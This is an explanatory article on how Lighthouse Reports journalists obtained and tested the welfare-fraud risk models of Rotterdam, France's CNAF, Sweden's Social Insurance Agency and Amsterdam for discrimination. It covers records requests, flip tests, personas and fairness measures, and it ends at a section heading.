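# How the Suspicion Machines journalists audit welfare-fraud algorithms

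## What the audits were and how the reporters obtained the systems

A welfare-fraud risk score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a government agency's software gives to a benefit claimant. A higher number means the software rates the person as more likely to have been overpaid or to have filled in an application incorrectly. Agencies in several European countries use these scores to choose whom to investigate. Since 2021, Gabriel Geiger and his colleagues at the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports have obtained several of these scoring systems and tested them for discrimination, in a series called Suspicion Machines. Their main tool is the public-records request, a request for government documents or data under a freedom-of-information law.

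The word "fraud" is misleading here. In a French court application that Amnesty International (2024) published in English, campaigners define the national family-benefits agency's score as the probability that a person was overpaid, whatever the reason. Rotterdam's model did not distinguish cheating from honest mistakes either.

A model learns to produce such scores from past cases. Rotterdam, the second-largest city in the Netherlands, collected records of welfare recipients it had already investigated and labelled each one "yes fraud" or "no fraud". A program then searched these records, known as the training data, for patterns that separate the two labels. According to Lighthouse Reports' Rotterdam methodology, the program used 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments. These facts are called input variables, or inputs. The result was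 the model file, a runnable model that turns one person's data into a risk score. The source code is the set of instructions developers wrote to build the model. In Rotterdam, the source code alone was not enough to score anyone.

An agency flags people for investigation if they score above its high-risk threshold. Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 recipients and referred the top tenth, while Amsterdam later set its threshold at 0.56. How many of the flagged people have done something wrong depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of a group that has what the model looks for. When Rotterdam investigated people at random, it found some breach of the rules in about 21 percent of cases. The share in the training data was about half, so the model learned from a group with far more rule-breaking than the city's recipients as a whole. To check whether a model flags the right people,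 an auditor needs outcome data, meaning records of what investigators found for each person flagged or sampled.

Some people in Rotterdam with high scores had their bank statements and proof of address checked. Others received a home visit, during which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. People lost some or all of their benefits over small errors, and some received large repayment demands. In France, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, investigators can arrive unannounced, question neighbours and scour bank records. More than 100,000 people a year face such an investigation there, nearly seven in ten of them because of a high risk score.

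The model for this kind of journalism was "Machine Bias", a 2016 investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica into COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica's reporters compared the predictions with what defendants went on to do, and found that COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Auditing outputs in this way can show that errors fall unequally, but not which input or design decision causes them. Geiger's team wanted to examine every stage of a system, from its inputs and training data through the type of model to the scores.

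The team also had claims to check, as Geiger recounts in Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023). Accenture, the consulting firm that helped Rotterdam build its model, had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in a white paper. Richard Moti, a Rotterdam alderman, had told the Dutch broadcaster VPRO that neither the algorithm's input nor its output contained any bias.

Four cases make up most of the work. The reporters obtained different materials in each case, and those materials determined what they could test.

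| Case | Published | Partner newsrooms | What the reporters obtained | What they did not get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | 2023 | WIRED, Vers Beton, Follow the Money, VPRO Argos | Source code, list of inputs, performance evaluations, model file; training data by accident | Outcome labels; the city also refused the training data |
| France (family-benefits agency, CNAF) | 2023 | Le Monde | Full source code for the models of 2010–2014 and 2014–2020, redacted code for the next one, overall results of investigations | Unredacted code for the model then in use; outcome data by group |
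| Sweden (Social Insurance Agency) | 2024 | Svenska Dagbladet | Outcome data on 6,129 investigations from 2017 | Code, inputs, newer data, the agency's own fairness results |
| Amsterdam | 2025 | MIT Technology Review, Trouw | Code, documentation, test results that the city computed | Records of individual applicants |

These cases came out of a wider search, and Lighthouse has given different figures for its size. In March 2023, Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) reported more than 100 requests across "a dozen countries". Four months later, Geiger wrote of more than a hundred requests across eight European countries, a difference that remains unexplained. The 2024 Swedish methodology gives the number of countries as nine. The 2025 Amsterdam methodology gives five, but that figure covers only countries whose algorithms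 the team investigated, not all those where it sent requests.

### The records-request toolkit

Before making a formal legal request, the team writes to an agency's press office and asks what AI software the agency uses, what it is called, what kinds of data go into it and whether a private company supplies it. In a later talk hosted by mySociety, the British organisation that runs the request website WhatDoTheyKnow, Geiger said these questions were basic enough not to alarm anyone. The answers show whether the agency uses a simple algorithm or machine learning, and their tone shows how cooperative the agency is likely to be. The team can then name the system in its formal request, which makes it harder for the agency to reject the request as too broad.

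The formal request follows a template. In the version that Ilagan, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Black Box*, showed to a conference of investigative journalists, it asks for the model file and the source code, the full set of inputs with their definitions, technical documentation, manuals for the people who act on the scores, tests and evaluations, documents describing the training data, and any data-protection, privacy or human-rights impact assessment. The Pulitzer Center guide ranks materials of this kind by how hard they are to get, and pairs most of them with questions that they help to answer:

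| Material | Difficulty | What a reporter can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker handbooks | Easy | How much caseworkers know about the system, and how their decisions feed back into it |
| Data or privacy impact assessments | Easy | Which risks the agency acknowledges, and what it has done about them |
| Input variables | Medium | Whether the model uses protected characteristics or obvious stand-ins for them |
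| Performance evaluations | Medium | How well the system does its job, and by whose criteria |
| Source code | Hard | What the developers chose on purpose |
| Model file | Hard | Which groups get higher scores |
| Training data | Very hard | Whether the past cases resemble the real population, and how the agency picked them |

The ranking is a rule of thumb. In the mySociety talk, Geiger sorted the same materials into three tiers and moved the caseworker manuals up to the second, with the materials an agency is more likely to resist releasing. The talk's first tier consists of documents that should exist for any large IT project: impact assessments, database documentation, and the tender or contract if a company is involved.

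The team may ask a cooperative agency for everything at once. With an uncooperative one, it splits its template request into parts and asks for the technical documents first. Geiger found that such agencies cut off contact once they realized someone meant to audit them, and that they looked for procedural grounds to stall, the easiest being that a request was too broad. Each set of documents makes the next request more precise, and if the agency then refuses to release the code, the reporters can still publish from the documents they have. But requesting in stages is slow. A Dutch authority commonly takes six months to answer, so three rounds can take a year and a half. A British one generally has about a month to answer, though it can extend that.

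The template needs changes to work well in different countries. In Britain a requester can ask an open question, such as what a piece of software is called, but in the Netherlands the request has to name a document. Geiger admits wasting a lot of time early on by sending the same text everywhere, and now recommends working with local partners and tracking every request. Another obstacle in Ireland is that requesters increasingly bear the costs. Other organisations have since built similar tools. Amnesty International's *Template Request for Information on the [X] Algorithm(s) Decision Making System* (2025) includes an annex for requesting three years of statistics on each model.

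Reporters can use records laws to get documents about a system, but not to find out whether it picked a particular person. The team therefore used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which gives people a right to see the data an authority holds on them. Welfare recipients in Rotterdam requested their own risk scores and the inputs used to calculate them.

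### How Rotterdam gave up its model and leaked its data

Rotterdam was the most open of the agencies from the start. *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an earlier account by Lighthouse Reports and VPRO, credits the city with voluntarily disclosing some of the code. The first batch of material contained the source code, the list of inputs with their relative importance, performance evaluations and the handbook for the city's data scientists. When the reporters went through the code, they noticed that the model file was missing. Without it, they could not determine how the model scored different groups or how a single input such as gender affected a score.

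Getting that file took about a year. While the formal appeal was pending, the reporters also negotiated with city officials. At one point the city agreed to create synthetic training data, meaning artificial records that resemble the real ones, from which the reporters could have built a similar but not identical model. At another it agreed to let them into its "basement" to run tests on the real data, on a computer with no network connection, and take away aggregate results. Each time, the city backed out when a deal seemed close. During the long silences that followed, the reporters filed new records requests, which produced a small but steady supply of documents and showed the city that they were not giving up.

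In September 2022 an independent committee heard the appeal. Dutch records law gave it little guidance on how to treat a machine-learning model, and at one point the chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the file, which runs in the programming language R, as a PDF. Days later the city invited the reporters to a meeting at city hall and agreed to hand over the model.

It is not entirely clear why the city released the file. Geiger strongly believes that the team would never have got it without the side negotiations. Lighthouse, in its March 2023 account, put more weight on the prospect of court action. The city's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, cited a wish to be open and to learn from outsiders. All three explanations may be true, but Geiger describes an agreement and mentions no ruling by the committee. Requesters elsewhere can cite an agreement with one city as an example,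 but they cannot enforce it.

Rotterdam released the training data by mistake. It had refused to share the data on privacy grounds and instead sent an HTML file, or web page, of histograms, which are bar charts showing how often each value of an input occurs. When the reporters opened the file's code, they found the real records behind the charts, row by row. The rows contained no names, telephone numbers or postcodes. The reporters could use them to work out whom the model scored highly, but because the rows lacked the "yes fraud" and "no fraud" labels, they could not tell whether investigators had found anything against those people.

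The team moved the data to a secure location and restricted access. After consulting privacy experts and media-freedom lawyers, it decided to keep the records for the analysis and delete them after publication, relying on the journalism exemptions in European data-protection law. Rotterdam confirmed the leak and said that it "should not have happened". The city reported the leak to its privacy officer and asked the reporters to delete the data.

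The reporters justified this by citing the public interest in examining a system that had selected thousands of people for investigation. Their argument is reasonable, though Geiger weakens it a little by writing that the training data made the experiment more robust but was not essential. The people whose records were in the data had no say in the matter. The team generated a synthetic dataset for outsiders who want to repeat the tests.

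Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, describes how unusual this access was. As a reporter at the American newsroom The Markup, he was regularly refused information on trade-secret grounds because private companies build many of the American systems. Most of his requests did not even ask for code or training data. He noted that the public got its first full picture of Rotterdam's model six years after its introduction in 2017.

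### The routes in France, Sweden and Amsterdam

In France, campaigners had done much of the legal work before the journalists got involved. CNAF, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales, scores more than 13 million households. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2022) asked CNAF for details of its algorithm, complaining that official notices gave little or no information about the inputs and their weights. In late 2022, it and another group, Changer de Cap, persuaded CADA, the French commission on access to administrative documents, that CNAF should release the source code of its earlier models.

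Le Monde sent its own request in June 2023. CNAF supplied complete code for the two retired models. It also supplied code for the model then in use, but replaced most of the input names with placeholders such as "variable_1", leaving ten legible, intentionally or not. The French code includes the weight of each input, so the reporters could calculate scores without a separate model file. They focused on the 2014–2020 model, the most recent one they could read in full.

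Sweden has one of the world's oldest freedom-of-information laws, yet Lighthouse Reports says the country's Social Insurance Agency is by far the least transparent body the team has dealt with. The agency denied its first request in October 2021 and kept refusing for three years. It would not reveal whether its models were trained on random samples, or even how many people they had flagged. In one email chain, a senior official wrote "let's hope we are done with him!" about a reporter, apparently forgetting that the reporter was copied on the emails.

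In 2018 the ISF, an independent body that oversees Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, reported that one of the agency's models did not ensure equal treatment. Ilagan and colleagues credit a source with pointing the team to the buried report. The reporters asked the ISF for the underlying data, and it released the dataset that the agency had withheld. The dataset covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 over a benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 were chosen at random. For each person, the data record whether investigators found a mistake. The model's code and inputs stayed secret, so the reporters knew what investigators had found but could not examine the model, which is nearly the reverse of the Rotterdam case.

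Amsterdam sent documents and code as soon as Lighthouse Reports requested them. Lighthouse dates the request to January 2023 in one place and to spring 2023 in another. The city was still developing its model and had worked to make it fair, and the reporters attributed its openness to this. Data-protection law barred the city from sharing records of individual applicants, so the reporters designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and sent back the totals. The totals were in confusion matrices, tables that count a model's correct and incorrect flags and non-flags. The city produced them for eight demographic splits and three datasets, and for the model before and after an attempt to remove bias.

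This resembles the plan for Rotterdam's basement, except that the reporters would have run those tests themselves, while in Amsterdam they had to trust the city's numbers. Lighthouse concedes that the city could have sent wrong or even invented figures. It saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports, which is some reassurance, though those reports also came from the city. The reporters worried more about reproducibility. The city could not recreate its own split of the records into training and test sets, and some of its new figures differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain.

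Exact totals from the real records were probably more useful to the reporters than a stripped-down or anonymised copy of the records would have been. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage, under different levels of access. It found that an auditor's estimates of differences between groups can become much less reliable when an agency strips down or anonymises individual records before handing them over. Whatever format the data comes in, though, auditors still have to trust whoever does the counting.

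### The objection that disclosure helps fraudsters

Rotterdam and Amsterdam withheld personal records, citing privacy. In every country, agencies argued that disclosing models and code would help people cheat, because fraudsters who knew what a model flags could arrange their affairs to avoid it. European records laws let an authority withhold documents whose release would hinder it in policing crimes or administrative offences. A memo by the trade union CGT Finances quotes a warning from CNAF's branch of the French social security system that fraudsters could "organise and assemble fraudulent files". The British welfare department relies on a similar exemption. Morgan Currie, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, told the mySociety audience that only seven of 51 requests about the department's automated fraud detection had fully succeeded.

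Geiger calls the argument "completely baseless" for the algorithms his team has investigated. The reporters replied to Rotterdam that most of the characteristics in its model are fixed or nearly so. Age mattered most, and people can't change their legal age to lower their score.

That reply is strong for age but weak for some of the other inputs. Rotterdam's model also used how many times a person had emailed the city and whether they played sports. The French model of 2014–2020 is a clearer example. A message to CNAF within the last two months lowered a person's score, a gap of three to four months raised it, and a gap of five months lowered it again. The reporters put the threshold at about 0.6, because 89 percent of flagged people had scored at least that much, and they calculated that the email input alone could raise a score from 0.52 to above the threshold. Anyone who knew this could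 write to the agency every few weeks. "Completely baseless" is therefore too strong, because the reporters' own finding that trivial behaviour can push a score over the threshold is also evidence that a claimant could manipulate one.

The trick helps only people whose other characteristics put them near the cutoff, and it doesn't protect them against random checks or tips from third parties. An agency can also design its model to be harder to game. In January 2026 CNAF published the code and weights of its new model while the model was in use. According to CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the agency left out data on "behaviour", such as logins, contacts and exchanges of documents. CNAF presents this as a measure against discrimination and does not mention gaming, but it also removes the inputs that a claimant could change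 most easily.

Claimants still control whether they lower the pre-filled amounts in their quarterly declarations, which is one of the algorithm's inputs. A cheat who reads the code might therefore leave a correct income figure alone, and the agency would have little reason to object. But an honest person might also hesitate to correct a figure that is too high, which is a real drawback of publishing the code.

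La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief in the campaigners' court case against CNAF, points out that the agency was still defending the confidentiality of the disputed code in court five days after publishing the new version. The campaigners had asked for the previous model on 28 January 2026 and had received no answer when they filed the brief.

The objection that disclosure would help people escape investigation is weakest against the Swedish requests for results. A claimant can't act on knowing how often a model flagged women or people born abroad, and the Social Insurance Agency declined to explain how such figures could help anyone avoid an investigation. As a test, the reporters eventually asked for information that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and the agency refused, saying it was confidential.

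## Testing the models of Rotterdam and France from the inside

With Rotterdam's model file, the reporters could score any record, real or invented. Because they had no outcome data, their tests measured whom the model flagged and which inputs were responsible, not whether those people had broken any rules. In France they had the formula behind the scores but no claimants' records, so they could score only invented records.

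### How Rotterdam's model turned 315 inputs into a score

Rotterdam used a gradient boosting machine, a model that combines many small decision trees. Each tree consists of up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and the answers lead to a number. The training program built 500 trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. To score someone, the model adds the numbers from all the trees and rescales the total to between 0 and 1.

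In a decision-tree model like this, the effect of one input depends on the others. Men and women can end up on different branches of a tree, where different questions follow, so changing the gender in a record may raise one person's score and lower another's. The reporters had to run the model on thousands of people to find the typical effect.

Fifty-four of the 315 inputs came from caseworkers' subjective judgements, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republication of the WIRED story. The system turned any written comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0. Praise for a client's drive therefore changed the score as much as a complaint that the client had none. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes fed into a risk score.

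The inputs also contradict two official descriptions of the model. In a 2021 written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government passed on an auditor's assurance that the inputs included no protected characteristics such as nationality. But they included gender, which Dutch equal-treatment law protects. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, states that the algorithm did not process age or health status. But age was the model's most important input, and *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an advisory commission's review of Rotterdam's inputs, also lists ADHD and visits to a psychologist among them.

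### The copy-and-flip test

The reporters used two definitions of equal treatment. Statistical parity holds when the model flags two groups at equal rates:

$$P(d = 1 \mid G = 1) = P(d = 1 \mid G = 0)$$

Here *d* = 1 means the model rates a person as high risk, and *G* is the person's group, such as 1 for women and 0 for men. The reporters treated the top 10 percent of scores as high risk, as the city did. A group is over-represented if more than 10 percent of its members score above that threshold. Rotterdam's code contained a similar check for gender, age, district and relationship status. The city never ran that script, but its director of income said the city ran similar tests and found some groups over-represented.

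A model can violate statistical parity without using the characteristic in question. If the women on welfare were younger than the men, a model that gave young people higher scores would flag more women even if it had no information on gender. Controlled statistical parity removes such differences by comparing people who are alike in every other respect:

$$P(d = 1 \mid G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 \mid G = 0, C = c)$$

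*C* stands for all the other characteristics, and *c* for one particular combination of them.

Real people who differ only in gender and match on the other 314 inputs are almost impossible to find, so the reporters created matched pairs from the 12,707 records in the training data. They made two copies of the records, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. They then compared each person's two scores. Any difference had to come from the gender input because nothing else in the record had changed.

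Some inputs can't sensibly change alone. A record that lists two children, for instance, must also describe a parent. Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 such dependencies in the code and data, and changed linked inputs together. For parenthood, the team made one copy in which nobody was a parent, another in which everyone had one child, and so on. Some inputs, such as the number of days at the current address, could take thousands of values. The team tested exact values for these, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 days, because a range might have straddled one of the trees' cutoffs and hidden its effect.

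These rules exclude impossible people but still allow improbable ones. Making everyone the parent of a young child, for example, produces some parents over 60. The training data probably included few such people, so the model's scores for them are less meaningful, but those scores count as much as anyone else's in the results.

Another weakness is that the team scored the same records the model was trained on, so the reporters repeated every test on a synthetic dataset. They generated it with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that approximates how each input is distributed and how the inputs vary together. Most results were similar. But the synthetic records are modeled on the same 12,707 people, so a group that is scarce in the original data is also scarce in the synthetic data.

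### What the flips found

About 11 percent of records scored above the high-risk threshold when everyone was set to female, compared with about 9 percent when everyone was set to male. The model flagged women 1.25 times as often as otherwise identical men. The average scores differed by only about 0.02, but a small shift can push people near the threshold over it.

The average gap between the real men and women in the data was smaller, at 0.01. Other characteristics partly hid the effect of gender; Lighthouse suggests that the women may have had better Dutch. In the synthetic data, the model flagged men slightly more often than women until the reporters held everything else equal. An auditor who compared only the flagging rates could have concluded that gender hardly mattered.

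Flipping had the opposite result for parents. The model flagged real parents a little more than twice as often as non-parents. But when the reporters gave everyone one child, only about 10.9 percent of people scored above the threshold, compared with the expected 10 percent. Most of the gap came from other traits that parents tend to have, such as having been in a relationship.

Language had a larger effect. About 20 inputs measured it. When the reporters changed all the inputs for Dutch proficiency together, the model flagged people with poor Dutch about 2.22 times as often as the same people with good Dutch. One input recorded the language a person spoke, and about half the people in the data had the code 0 for it. The city said it did not know what the 0 meant.

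The language result is the closest the Rotterdam audit came to a test for ethnic discrimination. Ethnicity was not an input, so the reporters could not flip it. They argued that language is a good stand-in, because 51 percent of people on municipal benefits nationally have a non-Western migration background and only 9 percent a Western one. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has called selection by language indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. But without records of people's origin, the reporters could not measure how much more often the model flagged, say, people of Moroccan origin than other recipients. A flip test can miss this kind of discrimination altogether, because it holds constant the language, district and living arrangements through which a person's origin affects the score.

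Age had the strongest effect of the inputs the reporters compared. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of that size would have had about 880. The Pulitzer Center's version of the story calls the sample of young people "effectively useless". That is fair for the under-27s, but scores fell steadily across ten-year steps of age, and 52 people can't account for that whole pattern.

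### Building personas

Real people have many characteristics at once, so the reporters also scored personas, which they call archetypes. They interviewed more than a dozen people in Rotterdam who had been investigated, and combined circumstances from those interviews with inputs that had raised scores in the earlier tests. "Sara" is a single mother of two with money problems. "Yusef" is an Arabic-speaking migrant who shares a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood and has not passed his Dutch exam. For each persona, the reporters made a copy of the data for every combination of its characteristics to see how adding each one changed the average score.

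The model flagged mothers with money problems almost three times as often as men with the opposite characteristics. The reporters then merged the two personas into a migrant mother, whom the model flagged more than five times as often as a single Dutch man. When they changed everyone in the data into a migrant mother, more than 26 percent of the records scored above the threshold.

These comparisons are extreme because the reporters chose characteristics partly because they raised the score, and gave the comparison person the opposite ones. The fivefold gap shows how far a few inputs can move the model's results. It doesn't estimate how often Rotterdam flagged actual migrant mothers, whose Dutch skills, finances and family histories vary.

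The published story also expressed the scores as places on a list of 30,000 recipients, where anyone above 27,000 risked investigation. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815th. Changing him to a woman added 4,542 places, having two children added 2,134, the end of a long relationship added 3,267 and trouble paying bills added 1,959. These changes produced the persona Sara, who ranked 28,717th. The ranks are rough because the city had supplied only the average score and a measure of spread. The reporters generated 30,000 artificial scores from a bell curve with those values and placed the personas among them.

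The academics van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (2025) that anyone could have identified the model's bias before its launch by studying the list of inputs. The list would have raised suspicions about language and family life, but it would not have shown that the length of the latest relationship affected the score while being single barely did, or that other inputs were hiding part of the effect of gender.

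### Whether some groups break the rules more often

Flagging one group more often doesn't prove that a model is unfair. If young people on welfare break the rules more often, even a perfectly accurate model would flag them at a higher rate. Lighthouse concedes this in its methodology and accepts that a fraud model should score some groups higher than others.

The reporters reply that recorded rates of rule-breaking depend on whom the city had already investigated. Rotterdam's training data mixed random checks with anonymous tips and "theme" investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. If most of the women in the data came from tips and most of the men from random checks, the model would learn to associate women with fraud even if both sexes broke the rules equally often, because tips probably uncover more violations.

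This is a good reason to distrust the recorded rates, but it doesn't show that the real rates are equal. Results from the random checks, broken down by group, would have been much better evidence of the real rates, but the city declined to provide outcomes by group or explain in detail how it had selected the people in the training data.

Even if the base rates were reliable, they would not settle whether the city should act on them. El Aazani and colleagues, whose commission included a city alderman, two representatives of the ombudsman's office and two academics, accepted age as a selection criterion but rejected gender, postcode and low literacy. They rejected low literacy for the strict, stressful checks they assumed Rotterdam was carrying out, but saw more room for it if the city used its checks to help people fix their paperwork.

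### Whether the model was better than chance

According to Rotterdam's internal documents, the model was 50 percent more accurate than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed its performance for the reporters and called it "essentially random guessing". She was looking at the model's ROC curve, which plots the share of rule-breakers the model flags against the share of everyone else it flags as the threshold for flagging changes. Random selection produces a diagonal line, and Rotterdam's curve was only slightly above it.

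The two descriptions are compatible. At the 21 percent rate of the city's random checks, 1,000 random investigations would find about 210 violations. If the 50 percent refers to how often an investigation finds a violation, 1,000 investigations chosen by the model would find about 315. A model like this that flagged the top 10 percent of scores would catch 15 percent of rule-breakers and flag about 9 percent of everyone else, which is just above the diagonal.

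Mitchell's phrase is therefore too strong if taken literally, because an extra 105 findings per thousand would be a real gain for the city. But investigators would still find nothing against the other 685 people, and Mitchell judged more broadly that the model fell short of the standard for responsible use.

### Rotterdam's reply and a later re-test

Rotterdam accepted the reporters' overall findings of bias and said it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. The city now agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, but pointed out that some Dutch-born residents also read poorly.

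The city objected more strongly to the word "fraud". In *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), an answer to a councillor, the city executive described the checks as periodic conversations with an income consultant that mostly turn up errors. It said consultants followed the same procedure whether the model or a random draw had picked the person, and that fraud investigations began with a tip or other concrete signal and never used the algorithm. El Aazani and colleagues agreed that this was the formal position, but found that people could experience the invitation as an accusation. The city's explanation also fits poorly with the "fraud" labels in its training data.

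Published responses to the Rotterdam analysis have focused more on which inputs a city should use than on the reporters' statistics. The closest to a technical re-test is a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Mathematical Validation of AI* (Versluis, 2025). Versluis trained new models on the reporters' synthetic data and compared how they scored 13 of the reporters' personas. Small changes to the data or its weighting could substantially alter which personas were over-represented. The thesis didn't reconstruct the city's exact model, so it neither confirms nor refutes the original ratios. The results are still a reason for caution in applying those ratios to other years, since Rotterdam rebuilt its model annually and the reporters tested only the version from 2020 and 2021. About 70 percent of that version's inputs matched those of the 2017–2018 model.

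### France's points-based model

The French model is much easier to take apart. It is a logistic regression, which works like a points system. Each of its 33 inputs has a set of possible values, and each value adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, from −0.81 to +0.89. The total is the raw score, *r*, which can range from −12.89 to 9.83. An S-shaped function called a sigmoid then converts it into a risk score, *s*, between 0 and 1:

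$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-r}}$$

A flip test would add little here, because a given change to an input shifts everyone's raw score by the same amount. Its effect on the risk score varies, because the curve that converts raw scores to risk scores is steepest in the middle. Lighthouse Reports therefore compared inputs by their points and used risk scores to show how close someone was to investigation.

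A gap in emails to CNAF could lift a claimant's risk score from 0.52 to above the 0.6 cutoff. Risk scores of 0.52 and 0.6 correspond to raw scores of about 0.08 and 0.41, so any change that adds 0.33 points to the raw score is enough. For someone with a raw score of −3, the same 0.33 points would raise the risk score only from about 0.05 to 0.06.

The reporters then built personas, such as a struggling parent with an income of €577 to €942 per household member. They fixed the inputs that defined each persona and varied all the others to find the lowest and highest possible raw scores. The average risk score was 0.33 for a family with a stable income and 0.66 for a disabled person in work.

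These are not averages over real people. The reporters averaged the sigmoid between a persona's minimum *a* and maximum *b*:

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \frac{1}{1+e^{-r}}\,dr$$

This averaging treats every raw score between *a* and *b* as equally likely. The extremes must be rare, since someone would need nearly every other input to push the score in the same direction. If most people are near the middle of their persona's range, the true gap between the stable family and the disabled worker is probably wider than the averages suggest. But inputs are also correlated. In Lighthouse's example, having a teenage child raises the score, but many parents of teenagers are over 34, which lowers it. Without claimants' records, the reporters could not tell which combinations were common.

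For the same reason, the evidence does not fully support the claim in Lighthouse Reports' *France’s Digital Inquisition* that the model flags only the most vulnerable. The model's points do favour people with high incomes and count against those on low-income or disability benefits. In CNAF's own figures for 2015, single-parent families' share of investigations was also more than double their share of claimants. But those figures cover all investigations, including ones the model did not start.

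The 0.6 cutoff also has weak support. The reporters took it from CNAF's figures on flagged people, but the investigation statistics CNAF released concern the model introduced in 2020. The reporters tested the 2014–2020 version, so they probably applied one model's cutoff to another model's scores. Cutoffs may also differ between CNAF's regional offices. The figures show that most flagged people scored above 0.6, but not that CNAF flagged most people who scored that high. The agency investigates roughly one household in a hundred each year, so a disabled worker with a score of 0.66 may never be investigated.

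The base-rate objection is harder to answer in France than in Rotterdam. CNAF trains its models on households it picked at random for an annual survey, so earlier targeting should influence the models less. The newer model also appears to do much better than random selection. About 35 percent of the households it flagged had to repay money, compared with roughly 15 percent of those checked at random in 2016 and 2017, though the two figures are from different years. Higher scores for some groups may therefore partly reflect more frequent overpayments. The reporters could not check this because CNAF did not release results by group.

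CNAF did not answer the reporters' detailed questions. In a general statement, it said it aimed to sort files by "their degree of complexity" and pointed out that some checks find that the agency owes the claimant money. This happened in 17 percent of the investigations that the newer model started. CNAF also said, without giving evidence, that its inputs were statistically justified, and that it used them "without discriminatory intent". Lack of intent is a limited defence because French law also prohibits indirect discrimination on grounds such as disability, age and economic vulnerability. CNAF's director, Nicolas Grivel, told Le Monde that the agency had never audited any of its models for bias.

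## Testing who is wrongly flagged in Sweden and Amsterdam

In Sweden and Amsterdam, unlike in Rotterdam and France, the reporters had outcome data. They could count how often each model flagged people who had done nothing wrong, and check whether the groups it flagged most often also made the most mistakes.

Both audits start from confusion matrices. The one below shows how Amsterdam's first model treated applicants with Dutch citizenship. Lighthouse Reports published the results as percentages, which work out to these counts for every 1,000 people:

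| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 209 (true positives) | 137 (false positives) | 346 |
| Not flagged | 261 (false negatives) | 393 (true negatives) | 654 |
| Total | 470 | 530 | 1,000 |

An auditor can divide the 137 false positives by three different totals:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 137 / 530 | 25.9% | Among people who did nothing wrong, what share did the model flag? |
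| False discovery rate | 137 / 346 | 39.6% | Among people the model flagged, what share had done nothing wrong? |
| False positive share | 137 / 1,000 | 13.7% | Among everyone in the group, what share did the model wrongly flag? |

Precision is the share of flags that were right, here 209 of 346, or 60.4 percent. It equals one minus the false discovery rate. The false negative rate is the share of cases worth investigating that the model missed, here 261 of 470, or about 56 percent.

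### Scaling up Sweden's random checks

The model picked 5,082 of the 6,129 people in the 2017 Swedish data on parental benefit, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. The model's picks alone were not enough to calculate a false positive rate, which also depends on how many blameless people the model did not pick.

The reporters used the random sample to estimate how many male applicants were blameless, meaning they had made no mistake. Men made up 43.94 percent of the sample, so the reporters assumed that men also made up 43.94 percent of the 977,730 people who applied that year, or 429,614. They multiplied this number by the share of men in the sample who had made no mistake. The false positive rate for men is the number of blameless men the model selected, divided by the estimated number of blameless male applicants.

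Each person in the random sample therefore represents about 934 applicants. The method also assumes that the model scored everyone who applied and selected only the 5,082 people. If it selected more, the true rates would be higher, but the ratios between groups would hold unless the missing people differed from the 5,082.

The rates themselves are tiny, since the model selected only about one applicant in 190. Lighthouse Reports therefore compared groups by ratio:

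| Comparison | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree to degree | 3.31 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below to above median income | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

A person has a foreign background in these figures if they, or both their parents, were born abroad.

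The reporters used a bootstrap to check whether the gaps could be due to chance. They drew 10,000 new samples from the data, returning each record to the pool after drawing it, and recalculated every gap for each sample. The p-value was the share of samples in which a gap went in the opposite direction. The differences were statistically significant. A bootstrap measures only random variation from sampling, so it would not reveal a mistake in the assumptions behind the scaling.

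Lighthouse counts six definitions of fairness but numbers only four of them. The first is statistical parity, the second compares false positive rates, and the third, predictive parity, compares precision. The fourth, equal burden, comes from researchers at the Technical University of Denmark. A model satisfies it if each group's share of the people selected equals its share of the people who made mistakes in a random sample. The other two are presumably a comparison of false negative rates, which the reporters also made, and a variant of equal burden that the ISF, the agency's supervisor, used in 2018. The ISF compared each group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the mistakes the model found.

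### Why the case is strongest for women

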